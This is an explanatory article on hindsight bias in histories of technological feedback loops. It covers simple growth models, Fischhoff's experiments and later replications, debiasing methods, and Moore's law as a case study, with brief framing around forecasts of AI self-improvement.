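# Hindsight bias in histories of technological feedback loops

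## What a technological feedback loop is, and how hindsight can distort its history

A technological feedback loop is a process in which one advance increases the resources or ability available for the next. Sales of one generation of computer chips help pay for the factory that makes the next, and early steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal. Forecasters study these loops because AI has begun to do part of the work of AI research, and looking at earlier loops is an obvious way to judge how far that could go. But forecasters already know how those loops turned out. Chips kept improving for decades, while airliners stopped getting faster, and it is hard to study the first ten years of either history without reading the outcome into them.

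Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) remark in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most technologies arguably have feedback effects, and that AI has had them for a long time. How strong a loop is and how long it stays strong therefore matter more than whether it exists. A stall is a lasting slowdown in the measure people were tracking, when they had expected growth to continue. A technology that slows as everyone had forecast has not stalled in this sense.

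Most of the debate about feedback loops in AI concerns the software feedback loop, in which AI improves the algorithms and training methods used to produce better AI. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes this loop from slower ones involving chip design and chip factories, and predicts that the software loop will start first.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and the usual question is how fast it would be. Definitions differ, and Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could automate all of them, so much of that takeoff happens before AI matches people at everything. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites preliminary evidence suggesting that automated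 research could squeeze years of AI progress into months or less.

### A simple model of growth

A one-line equation captures most of what people mean when they say that a loop fades or takes off:

dA/dt = cA^p

Here A is the level of the technology on a chosen scale, dA/dt is the amount added per year, c sets the initial pace, and p is the returns exponent. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, cA^(p−1). When p is 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. When p is below 1, the rate falls as A rises, so the technology keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. When p is above 1, the rate rises with A and growth is hyperbolic, meaning the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the same equation, with r as the exponent.

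If A starts at 1 and c is 0.1 a year, every version initially grows at 10% a year. With p = 0.8, the solution is (1 + 0.02t)^5. With p = 1.2, it is 1/(1 − 0.02t)^5, and the denominator reaches zero in year 50.

| Year | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 2.49 | 2.72 | 3.05 |
| 25 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 32 |
| 50 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After ten years, the other two versions are within about 12% of the middle one, roughly what one extra year of growth would add. A modest measurement error or a single lucky year could hide the difference. Forty years later, one version has improved 32-fold and another 148-fold, while the equation for the third no longer gives a meaningful value.

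A historian looking back from year 50 at the loop with p = 0.8 can see that growth slipped from 10% to 8.3% over the first decade and call this the first sign of exhaustion. In the loop with p = 1.2, growth rose from 10% to 12.5% over the same period, which the historian can just as easily call the first sign of takeoff. Both readings are correct about the equation, but someone with only ten years of noisy records could not have reached either with any confidence.

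*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long an observer would need, under very favourable conditions, to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth with at most a 5% chance of error either way. In the paper's model, improvements arrive at random times, and the observer sees every one and knows both the starting rate and how strong any acceleration would be. With an exponent of 1.39, the observer needs to see 130 improvements of 1% each, by which time the technology has improved more than threefold. If progress comes in doublings, the observer needs nine, a 512-fold improvement. If the observer doesn't know in advance how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of observations is enough, because the acceleration could always be too weak to detect with that number. These results are illustrative and depend on the model. Real observers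 also have information besides the curve, and may know the physics or what the next factory will cost, so a correct early forecast was not necessarily luck.

A growth curve can also mislead readers about what caused the growth. The equation treats the loop as the only source of growth, but technologies also draw on outside money and researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the exponent is well below 1 once economists hold research effort constant, so steady growth has needed ever more effort. Steady exponential growth can therefore come from a weakening loop to which people kept adding money and researchers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) states more generally that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a loop that amplifies itself.

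Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects to see infinite growth. Something missing from the model must take over before the date when the model predicts it. He also shows that the model reaches infinity only if the time for each trip around the loop shrinks towards zero. If each trip takes some minimum time, growth can still be faster than any exponential, but it remains finite at every date.

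The logistic curve, or S-curve, adds a ceiling. It starts out almost exponentially and flattens as it nears the limit. With the same starting point, the same 10% growth rate and a ceiling of 100, it reaches 2.67 after ten years, against 2.72 for the pure exponential, so the early part of an S-curve is little help in estimating the ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) gives a reason besides noise. The first users of a new technology may differ from later ones, in which case early sales contain no information about where adoption will level off, and a fitted S-curve gives only false certainty. *Characterizing the Initial Phase of Epidemic Growth on some Empirical Networks* (2017) similarly found that a limited number of generations of infection is often not enough to distinguish slow exponential growth from the polynomial growth that p below 1 produces.

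The error can also lean towards pessimism. According to *Forecasting* (2020), fitting programs tend to flatten an S-curve as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse. A forecaster who trusts the fit will expect growth to stall too early. Hindsight adds another distortion, because people can easily slide from "there was a limit somewhere" to "growth had to stop when it did", when a physical ceiling supports only the first claim.

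### Four errors that are easy to run together

Hindsight bias is the error of rating an outcome as more likely, or more foreseeable, than it seemed beforehand, after learning that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff began measuring the effect in experiments in the 1970s. Suppose an engineer in year 10 of the example above gives acceleration a one-in-three chance. In year 45, when p is 1.2 and A is 100,000, the engineer remembers having thought it probable.

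Survivorship bias occurs when a sample includes successes but leaves out failures. Suppose a forecaster estimates how long feedback loops last by studying chips, steam power and the internet, chosen because they are famous for growing. Even if the forecaster judged each case fairly, the estimated average duration would be too high.

Retrospective determinism is the mistake of inferring that something had to happen because it did happen. An example is the claim that a worldwide open network was bound to come because the internet spread across the world. The term goes back to the French philosopher Henri Bergson, whose own position was more radical. Sinclair (2014) explains in *Bergson on Possibility and Novelty* that Bergson thought we project even the *possibility* of a thing into the past once the thing exists. The inference about the internet is faulty even if Bergson's view is wrong.

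Technological determinism is a theory of history, included here only because people confuse it with the other terms discussed. It holds that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Critics mostly use the name as a reproach, but the theory can be defended and may be right within limits. Where armies compete hard, for instance, a state that refuses a much better weapon risks defeat by one that adopts it, so it has less choice than a list of options would suggest. A determinist can argue from this competitive pressure without making a logical mistake, but arguing only from the fact that the weapon spread is retrospective determinism.

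A person can avoid one of these errors and still make the others. A forecaster who wrote down "90% likely" in advance and turned out to be right has no hindsight bias about that forecast, but may still have reached the 90% by looking only at survivors.

### Three claims of inevitability

A historian who calls a technology inevitable may mean that it would have appeared sooner or later, that it would have appeared about when it did, or that it would keep growing at the same pace. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

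Much of the evidence that technologies were bound to appear comes from simultaneous invention. In 1876 Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with the telephone a few hours before Elisha Gray. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959. Kevin Kelly's essay *Progression of the Inevitable* adds the steamboat, which had five claimants. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in 1922 and, as AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* summarizes them, concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, but unknowable in advance. People who cite the list tend to leave out that last qualification. The writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily's *Great minds think alike* (2025), reviewed the history and found multiple invention "extremely common". He thinks the ideas behind inventions are often fairly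 obvious, because many people work on the same important problems with the same available materials.

In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy argues that the lists show that two people can have the same idea, but not how often it happens, because nobody compiled them by surveying all ideas. This is survivorship bias again, or something close to it. Broader counts give much lower figures. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies about a 2.5% chance that a rival publishes a given project first, a near-census of protein structures gives 2.9%, and records of disputes between American patent applicants give about 0.02%. If the chance that someone else makes a discovery is 2–3% a year, then after twenty years probably nobody else will have made it.

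Clancy concludes that chance matters less for ideas that look important in advance, because they attract far more people. If the chance that someone finds such an idea is 10% a year, the chance that nobody finds it for twenty years drops to 12%. On this view, the main developments in technology are fairly secure, but the smaller ones are not. This probably reconciles Clancy with Potter, whose examples are problems that many people already wanted to solve. Ideas whose importance became clear only afterwards are easier to miss. They are a problem for histories of feedback loops, because hindsight makes it look as though everyone must have been pursuing them.

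Simultaneous invention gives weaker support to claims about timing. Because two people filed claims to the telephone within hours of each other, removing one of them would have delayed it very little. But the telephone might still have been possible earlier, and it might not have come when it did without whatever prompted both inventors. In another passage that (Roughly) Daily reprints, Potter notes that the science and components behind the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were in place for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. The Cold War offers something like a natural experiment. Clancy recounts that the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years. When contact with Soviet mathematicians opened up, he learned that they had done a lot of work on problems of that kind.

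Simultaneous invention is almost no help in judging claims about pace, because sustained growth requires repeated successes rather than a single invention. A technology that doubles every two years for fifty years must double 25 times in a row. If each doubling had a 95% chance of arriving on schedule, independently of the others, the chance of the full run would be 28%; at 99% each, it would be 78%. Real doublings are not independent. Firms that fall behind may spend more to catch up, which makes the full run more likely, while a loss of funding can threaten every later doubling. Still, the calculation shows why a technology's growth record can be surprising even if its invention was almost certain. Evidence about pace has to come from what each further gain cost, who was willing to pay for it and what people expected at the time.

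A technology can be likely to appear without being likely to keep improving quickly. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany invented the jet engine independently in the 1930s, which is about as strong as historical evidence gets that an invention was likely to appear. Yet aircraft speed rose quickly only until the 1960s and hardly increased after that.

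## What experiments show about hindsight and judgments of inevitability

Most experiments on hindsight bias descend from a paper that Baruch Fischhoff wrote as part of a doctorate at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students accounts of about 150 words of events they were unlikely to know, each with four possible outcomes. The events were a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and the cases of two psychotherapy patients. One group read only the account. Four other groups read the same account with one extra sentence at the end, which gave each group a different outcome as the true one. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been. These are the averages for the Gurkha war, with about 20 students in each group:

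| Outcome | Readers who knew no outcome | Readers who believed this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The figures in the last column add up to 171%, although at most one of these outcomes could have happened. Fischhoff ran the test six times with different events and students, which gave 24 comparisons like the four in the table. In all 24, readers gave an outcome a higher probability when they believed it had happened. The increase averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. The odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) roughly doubled.

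Fischhoff called the effect "creeping determinism", and the name fits because only 2.1% of the students who had heard an outcome rated it as 100% certain. A historian who writes that a technology had to succeed makes a much stronger claim than almost any of them did.

Learning an outcome raised readers' estimates of its likelihood more when that outcome had seemed less likely. Some of that pattern is probably due to chance, because a group that happens to start with a low estimate will also show a large rise. The effect applied to failures as much as to successes, since readers who believed the British had lost also found a Gurkha victory more likely. The experiment gives no reason to think that a history of a technology that stalled would be safer from this error than a history of one that kept growing.

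Students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each of the twelve facts in the account had mattered. Readers who believed the British had won gave an average rating of 5.78 to the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who didn't know the outcome. The remark that the campaign had not been glorious got 5.89 from readers who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.61 from those who believed the British had. These differences are partly reasonable, since a fact that helps explain a victory may not help explain a defeat. A historian of technology has thousands of such facts to choose from, and can present the same price war as the reason costs kept falling or the reason the research budget ran out.

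### Whether people notice the change

In Fischhoff's second experiment, 80 other students read the accounts with an outcome attached and were asked to answer as if they had not known it. They mostly failed, and their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of people who really had not known it. The gap was slightly smaller than the 10.8 points in the first experiment, but the difference could easily have been chance. Their ratings of the facts also shifted. Students who had read of a British victory thought they would have seen the importance of the officers' caution even without knowing the outcome.

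The Gurkha war, the example people usually cite, gave the weakest result here. Students trying to ignore a British victory put its probability at 29.8%, compared with 29.4% among those who had never been told of it. For two of the other three endings, the estimate was lower among students told that ending. Fischhoff saw no reason for this except sampling error, which is plausible with groups of 15 to 20. The evidence that people can't ignore a known outcome comes mainly from the other three events.

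The third experiment is closest to what historians do. Fischhoff asked 94 students to guess how students elsewhere, who didn't know the outcome, had answered. Those who had been told an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who hadn't. They assumed that other people could see what they themselves saw only because they knew the outcome.

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also studied real forecasts. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher figures than they had for events they thought had happened, and lower ones for events they thought had not. Many events they had originally called very unlikely did happen, but they remembered giving almost none of those events such low odds,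 which hid the overconfidence of their original forecasts.

### When an outcome should change the estimate

Raising a probability estimate after learning the outcome isn't always a mistake. Fischhoff gives the example of a judge who has seen four wars indistinguishable from the one being judged, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the judge hears of another Gurkha victory, the judge should raise the estimate above 50%.

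Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate how far one more case should move a forecast. After s successes in n comparable cases, the rule puts the chance of success in the next case at (s + 1)/(n + 2). It assumes that, before seeing any cases, the forecaster thought every success rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible. For a forecaster who knows of two feedback loops that ran for long and two that stalled, the rule gives 3/6, or 50%. Another long-running loop would raise this to 4/7, or 57%, and another stalled one would lower it to 3/7, or 43%. Multiplying the odds by 1.96, the average in Fischhoff's first experiment, would raise the 50% to 66%, more than twice the increase under the rule.

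The comparison is a little unfair to Fischhoff's students, though, because they had presumably never read about such a war. Under Laplace's rule, a success multiplies the odds by (s + 2)/(s + 1), where s is the number of successes already seen. That factor is 1.1 after nine successes, 1.33 after two, and exactly 2 after none. A student who doubled the odds could therefore claim to be learning about wars of this kind from a first example. The first experiment can't rule that out, but the second can, because participants were asked what they would have said without knowing the outcome, and the right adjustment for that question is zero.

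An outcome can justify changing the forecast for the next case and the estimate of how strong the causes were in this one. If a technology keeps improving for forty years, that is some evidence that the physics was favourable all along, but not that engineers in the tenth year had good reason to know it.

Learning and distorted memory can occur together. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people estimated the values of objects and then learned the true values of some of them. Afterward, they remembered their estimates as closer to the truth than they had been, but they also made better estimates for new objects. By analogy, a historian may understand an industry better for knowing how it turned out and still be wrong about what people in it once expected.

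Even the modest rise to 57% is too large if the forecaster heard of the fifth case only because it succeeded. That would be survivorship bias, which adjusting for hindsight bias cannot correct.

### How large the effect is

Later research often found the bias, but it was usually smaller than its fame suggests. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely. With two groups of equal size, that corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. They calculated that the bias might change nobody's decisions or, at most, those of 7% to 27% of people, depending on the task and the kind of outcome information. The effect could be unusually large for almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the height of a mountain, and it also depended on how familiar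 people were with the task.

By the time Blank, Musch and Pohl surveyed the field in *Hindsight Bias*, it included more than 150 articles and chapters and two meta-analyses. The second meta-analysis, by Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), found an average effect of about 0.39 standard deviations, close to the result of the first.

Results vary more among direct replications of Fischhoff's work. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated his second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. If the estimates follow a bell curve, this means that the average person who has heard the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 73% of those who haven't. Chen and colleagues also repeated an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, which is closer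 to forecasting because it asks about the future. Some participants are told the first result of a scientific experiment and judge how likely it is to recur, while others make the same judgment about results they have only imagined. Among 608 participants, those who knew the result were 0.40 standard deviations more confident that it would recur.

Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, also repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, with 431 people in Brazil and a plan registered in advance. They found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations. The printed confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, isn't centred on that estimate, so one of the three numbers may be a misprint.

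The Brazilian study could easily have missed a small effect, but it should have detected one as large as Chen and colleagues found. If its participants filled five equal groups, as in Fischhoff's design, a comparison of two groups would detect an effect of 0.60 about 97% of the time, one of 0.35 about 63% and one of 0.12 only about 12%. Language, population or the way each team adapted the old material may explain the difference between the two results.

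A public register of replications of Fischhoff's 1975 paper lists one more failed attempt, by Pinto (2024). Like the Brazilian team, Pinto combined the experiment with measures of depressive symptoms, and the two reports use almost the same wording for their main result. They may share data, in which case they shouldn't count as two independent failures.

Fischhoff is more confident in his retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), which cites evidence from many experimental and real-world settings, though he is assessing a field he founded. The two meta-analyses and Chen's large replication make it hard to doubt that the bias exists. But they don't support subtracting a standard amount from every historian's judgment, and the right correction for a particular history could be close to zero.

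### Why explanations matter

Part of the variation may arise because hindsight bias has several components. In *I knew it all along*, von der Beck (2018) follows earlier psychologists in separating three of them. People misremember what they predicted, feel that the event was bound to happen, and feel that they could have foreseen it. Each can occur without the others. A person can remember an election forecast perfectly and still think the result was inevitable, and a historian can call a technology inevitable while admitting that nobody saw it coming. Old forecasts are direct evidence about what people remembered and foresaw, but only indirect evidence about what was inevitable.

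The sense of inevitability seems to depend on having an explanation. According to the theory von der Beck uses, people who learn of an event look for its causes, pick out the ones that fit the outcome and give them extra weight. The easier this is, the more inevitable the event seems. If people can't find a satisfying cause, they show no hindsight bias, and surprise can even reverse the bias.

It is hard to predict how strongly hindsight bias would affect experts on technology. They know their material much better than a student in an experiment who has read 150 words about Nepal, and they can look up what people wrote at the time. But they also know of far more possible causes, so they can nearly always build a convincing explanation for whatever happened.

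Hindsight bias may not require a known outcome. In two of von der Beck's studies, people who had only a plausible guess about what had happened showed distortions about as large as those of people who knew the outcome. Someone writing about a technology that is still growing might therefore make its future seem inevitable.

### From individual judgment to written history

Books and articles could be less biased than the people who write them, because authors check sources and editors raise objections. Psychologists tested this on Wikipedia, which keeps every earlier version of an article, by comparing versions written before and after a wide range of events. They found no hindsight bias in most cases. The exception was articles on disasters, whose later versions selected and presented information in ways that made the event look more likely and more foreseeable. Another study, of a state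 election, found the bias in individuals but not in the corresponding Wikipedia article.

German and Vietnamese participants who already knew about the 2011 disaster at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant read the article on the plant, either in a version from before the disaster or in one from eight weeks after it began. Those who read the later version, which discussed the disaster's causes, rated the disaster as more inevitable and more foreseeable. Some of that difference may be ordinary learning, because the later version contained real information about what had gone wrong. Von der Beck's other studies give stronger evidence that bias passes from authors to readers. More biased authors wrote more biased articles, and reading a biased article could increase the reader's bias.

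Von der Beck suggests that the bias appeared in articles about disasters but not elections because a disaster creates an unusually strong demand for an explanation. Histories of famous technologies probably resemble the disaster articles in this respect, since readers buy a book about the internet largely to learn why it became so widespread. But this is an extrapolation, because none of the experiments described here used an account of a technology growing over decades. They show how such an account could mislead, but not how often it does. The nearest practical problem may be patent evaluation, which Fischhoff's retrospective lists among the areas the bias affects. A patent examiner who already knows about an invention has to decide whether it would have been obvious before anyone made it.

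Even a historian who weighs each document fairly has to choose which documents to include. The US State Department began storing its diplomatic cables electronically in 1973, and 1,952,029 cables survive from then through 1979. Decades later, historians compiling the official record of American foreign policy included 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand. In 2019, a team of computer scientists and historians tested whether anyone could have predicted which cables would be chosen. They scored each cable on signs of its importance at the time, such as its secrecy level and whether its author wanted senior officials to see it.

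The diplomats recognized many of the biggest events. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned matters such as the Iranian Revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. With equal numbers of chosen and unchosen cables, the score separated them with an accuracy of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. With the full collection, accuracy fell to 0.05. The researchers then trained a program on the text and markings of cables up to 1978 and the historians' choices for those years, and tested it on cables from 1979. It flagged 200 cables, of which the historians had chosen 27. The diplomats' own marks would have flagged 770, of which the historians had chosen 17.

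This result gives an idea of how much the selection hides, but it doesn't measure hindsight bias, because any method would struggle to find one item in eleven hundred and another team of historians might have chosen differently. A reader of the official volumes sees 1,723 documents that turned out to matter, and can easily think that officials should have noticed them among nearly two million. The history of a technology involves a similar selection, because it quotes the memo that led to a successful product and leaves out the equally confident memos that led nowhere.

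### Ways of reducing the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias doesn't help much. Fischhoff tested warnings in 1977, and the bias persisted. The 2025 retrospective concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might work. Writing in groups doesn't reliably reduce the bias either. Von der Beck cites studies in which groups were as biased as individuals, and one in which they were more biased.

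Thinking about how things could have gone otherwise has worked better. Von der Beck lists several experiments in which it reduced the bias, apparently because it reminded people how uncertain the situation had been. But it can also lead people to give the alternatives too much probability. For a 2001 paper, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked experts to judge when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had become inevitable, and how long more violent endings had remained possible. Experts who first divided the violent endings into more specific ones, such as a war confined to the Caribbean or one that spread beyond it, gave them more probability in total than experts who considered them as a single possibility. Tetlock and Lebow found the same effect when they asked about the rise of the West to world power, a question that overlaps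 with historians' disputes over why Britain industrialized first.

Suppose a historian thinks there was a 20% chance that some technology would stall in its second decade. A colleague then asks separately about a recession, a failed factory, a lost lawsuit, a ban and a physical obstacle. A 10% chance of causing a stall seems plausible for each, and unless they overlap, the total is now 50%, even though the historian has learned nothing new about the technology. A long list of things that might have gone wrong can therefore exaggerate contingency, just as a smooth story can exaggerate inevitability. One check is to estimate the overall chance of a stall first, and then require the chances of the separate causes to add up to it.

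Tetlock also co-wrote *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025), which proposes testing historians on evidence they haven't seen. Historians would write down what they expect closed archives to contain and how confident they are. Organizers could also run tournaments in which experts who know the background predict what newly released documents show. The same methods could work for technology companies' internal cost estimates and plans. A historian who thinks that everyone in an industry expected rapid growth should be willing to bet that the planning files show it.

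Gill and colleagues expect predictions recorded in advance to protect against hindsight bias, but whether they do is an open question. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* quotes a 2026 paper by Hartmut Blank and colleagues, who say researchers have merely assumed that they show hindsight bias about their own predictions and need preregistration to protect against it. A dated prediction still shows what its author expected, even if that author later feels sure of having known the outcome all along. But it can't show whether the outcome was inevitable, because a forecaster may be right by luck or wrong about something that was very likely to happen.

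## Moore's law: chip progress from 1965 to today

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon that carries many electronic components and the wires connecting them. Most components on a modern chip are transistors, the switches that do the computing. Moore's law is the rule of thumb that the number of components on a chip doubles every year or two. It is the most famous case of a technology that kept improving for decades. It is also useful for studying hindsight because Gordon Moore published a prediction with a number and a date before anyone knew the outcome.

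Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early Californian chipmaker, when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). His argument was about cost. A simple circuit costs about the same however many components it holds, so adding components lowers the cost of each. But larger circuits are more likely to contain a defect that ruins them, and beyond some size the losses outweigh the savings. Moore estimated that cost per component was lowest at 50 components per circuit in 1965. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and he saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which meant about 65,000 components by 1975.

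Moore drew the trend through five points. The first was a single transistor from 1959, the middle three were commercially available integrated circuits from Fairchild, Moore's own company, and the last was a chip that Fairchild had not yet released. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, the article began as an internal Fairchild paper. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Moore recalled that he had not expected much precision and was mainly trying to show that the technology had a future.

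Many engineers doubted that it did. Chips cost much more than hand-wired circuits, and their only real customers were NASA and the US military, as the lithography specialist Chris Mack explains in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. By 1975 Intel, which Moore had co-founded in 1968, had a memory chip with about 32,000 components. That was half the forecast, since the number of components had doubled nine times in ten years rather than ten times. The forecast was very good for such a long extrapolation, but data from three commercial chips could not have justified much confidence in it beforehand.

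### The 1975 revision

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore broke down the growth in components per chip since 1959. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines let manufacturers fit about 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these gave a 640-fold increase. Annual doubling implied an increase of about 65,000-fold, so another factor of about 100 had come from what he called circuit and device cleverness, which largely meant using space that earlier designs had wasted. The newest memory chips, charge-coupled devices (CCDs), had hardly any wasted space, so Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore expected doubling to slow to about every two years by the end of the decade.

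This forecast improved on the one from 1965 because it gave a reason for the rate to change, but it was still wrong. Moore knew that Intel was about to announce a CCD memory with four times the capacity and was working on one with sixteen times, and he expected them to sustain annual doubling for a while. Then engineers found that stray particles from chip packaging were corrupting stored data. CCDs were especially vulnerable, and Intel never sold the new ones. Growth slowed immediately instead of around 1980. Complexity grew about sixfold over five years, instead of the 32-fold that annual doubling would have produced, so the forecast for 1980 was roughly five times too high.

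Moore admitted in 1995 that he would have done better to trust his own calculation. If cleverness had stopped contributing in 1975, the other two factors would have doubled complexity about every 21 months, which closely matches the later record. His inside knowledge of unreleased products had made the forecast worse. People who remember only that he predicted a two-year doubling credit him for the rate but overlook his error in timing.

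### Several rules under one name

Later writers changed both what was supposed to double and how quickly. Over twenty years, the fastest of the versions below predicts about 1,700 times as much growth as the slowest.

| Version | What doubles | Doubling time | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components per chip at the lowest cost per component | 12 months | 1,000,000-fold |
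| Popular press | Computer performance | 18 months | 10,000-fold |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chips | 24 months, from about 1980 | 1,000-fold |
| Later fit to memory chips | Transistors per square millimetre | 26 months | 600-fold |

The origin of the 18-month figure is unclear. The 26-month figure comes from 43 observations of memory-chip density from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. Steady exponential growth explains 76% of the variation in those observations and 97% of the variation in processor speed, which grew at a similar rate. Both fits are reasonably good, but the 26-month rule was never a forecast. Moore had said only that the doubling time might be about two years, so people could attach his name to any similar rate that the industry turned out to follow.

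Some of the law's reputation for regularity also comes from a single graph. Moore's 1975 plot shows no chips from 1965 to 1968. He wanted to show the limit of what manufacturers could make, and he explained in 1979 that products close to that limit were hard to find from those years. But in 1977 Robert Noyce, Intel's other founder, reprinted the plot in *Science* with a label that no longer restricted it to complex chips. Readers could easily take it for a history of all chips, with almost twenty years of unbroken growth. The plot left out the chips that would have fallen below the line, which is an example of survivorship bias.

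Rates also differed between products and between firms. Mack puts the doubling time at about two years for processors and 18 months for memory chips, which are easier to design. The historian Christophe Lécuyer, in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), describes Moore's law as a tool that Moore designed to push innovation at Fairchild and Intel, sell their chips and beat their competitors. On his account, it was primarily a target that a leading company set for itself. A leader can keep to a schedule that other firms miss, so a plot of the best chip each year will look smoother than progress did at most companies.

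### How each generation helped pay for the next

The feedback loop in chips was mostly economic. For decades, manufacturers kept the cost of a square centimetre of finished silicon about constant, so fitting more transistors into the same area made each one cheaper. According to Mack, they did this by raising the share of chips that worked from about 20% in the 1970s to 80–90%, using larger wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips), and printing circuits with machines that cost 100 times as much as those of 35 years earlier but worked 100 times as fast. By 2015, the cost of a transistor had fallen from $30 in 2015 dollars to around a billionth of a dollar.

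Smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, at least until the early 2000s. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. It gave customers a reason to replace computers that still worked.

Cheaper transistors bring in more revenue only if people buy enough more of them. If the price halves and people buy 50% more, revenue falls by a quarter. In 1995 Moore credited much of the industry's progress to "a fantastically elastic market", meaning that lower prices led people to buy so much more that total spending rose. Birnbaum and Williams reported in *Physics and the Information Revolution* (2000) that the chip market had been doubling about every five years, or growing by 15% a year. Over the long run, the cost per transistor fell by more than 30% a year. If prices followed costs, the number of transistors sold must have grown by at least 64% a year.

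One group of insiders was also most wrong about demand. Kevin Kelly's essay *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* reprints Moore's memory of a 1964 conference at which executives made forecasts for about ten years ahead. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected the industry to sell 750 million logic gates (small circuits that each perform one logical operation) a year. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on a wafer, and Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Together, these forecasts implied that the whole industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year, at a total cost of $30,000. At the time, Moore thought Haggerty was perceptive and Knowles was ridiculous. Knowles turned out to be right, Hogan was close after allowing for inflation, and Haggerty's forecast was far too low. Moore told the story long after the outcome was known, but it suggests that even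 people who foresaw the technology did not foresee the demand for it.

The revenue then had to cover the next factory. When Intel started in 1968, a typical piece of production equipment cost about $12,000. In 1995 Moore expected that to reach $12 million within a couple of years, and he expected work on a $3 billion factory to start by 1998. Under Rock's law, another industry rule of thumb, the cost of a factory doubles every four years. Over twenty years it grows 32-fold, while a market that doubles every five years grows 16-fold. Firms can cope for a time by building fewer and larger factories, but Moore thought that money would increasingly limit how fast chips improved. He also calculated that, at the industry's growth rate, chips would make up the entire world economy by the middle of the 21st century, so growth had to slow at some point.

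### Whether the trend needed design software

One part of the loop depended directly on what chips could do, because engineers design new chips with software that runs on existing ones. Moore was already hoping for "design automation procedures" in 1965, when engineers still drew most circuits by hand.

Shape of Code's *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* claims that without this software, Moore's law would have reached its limit in the early 1980s, at around 150,000 transistors per chip. Doubling the number of transistors on a hand-drawn chip takes twice as many engineers, it argues, so the work eventually becomes too expensive or too hard to coordinate.

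The claim fits processors much better than memory. A memory chip repeats one small cell many times, so designers can draw the cell once and copy it. Much of the evidence for Moore's law after 1975 came from memory chips, and their growth would probably have continued for years with fairly simple tools.

The date is doubtful even for processors. Suppose a leading processor needed 100 designers in 1982 and the number doubled every two years. It would have needed 3,200 by 1992, which a rich company might have managed, and about 100,000 by 2002, which no company could have. That looks like a slowdown over a decade or more, and firms could have delayed it by reusing blocks of circuitry. Engineers were also already using computers to help design chips in the 1970s, so they would not have gone back to drawing by hand if they had lacked only the tools of the 1980s.

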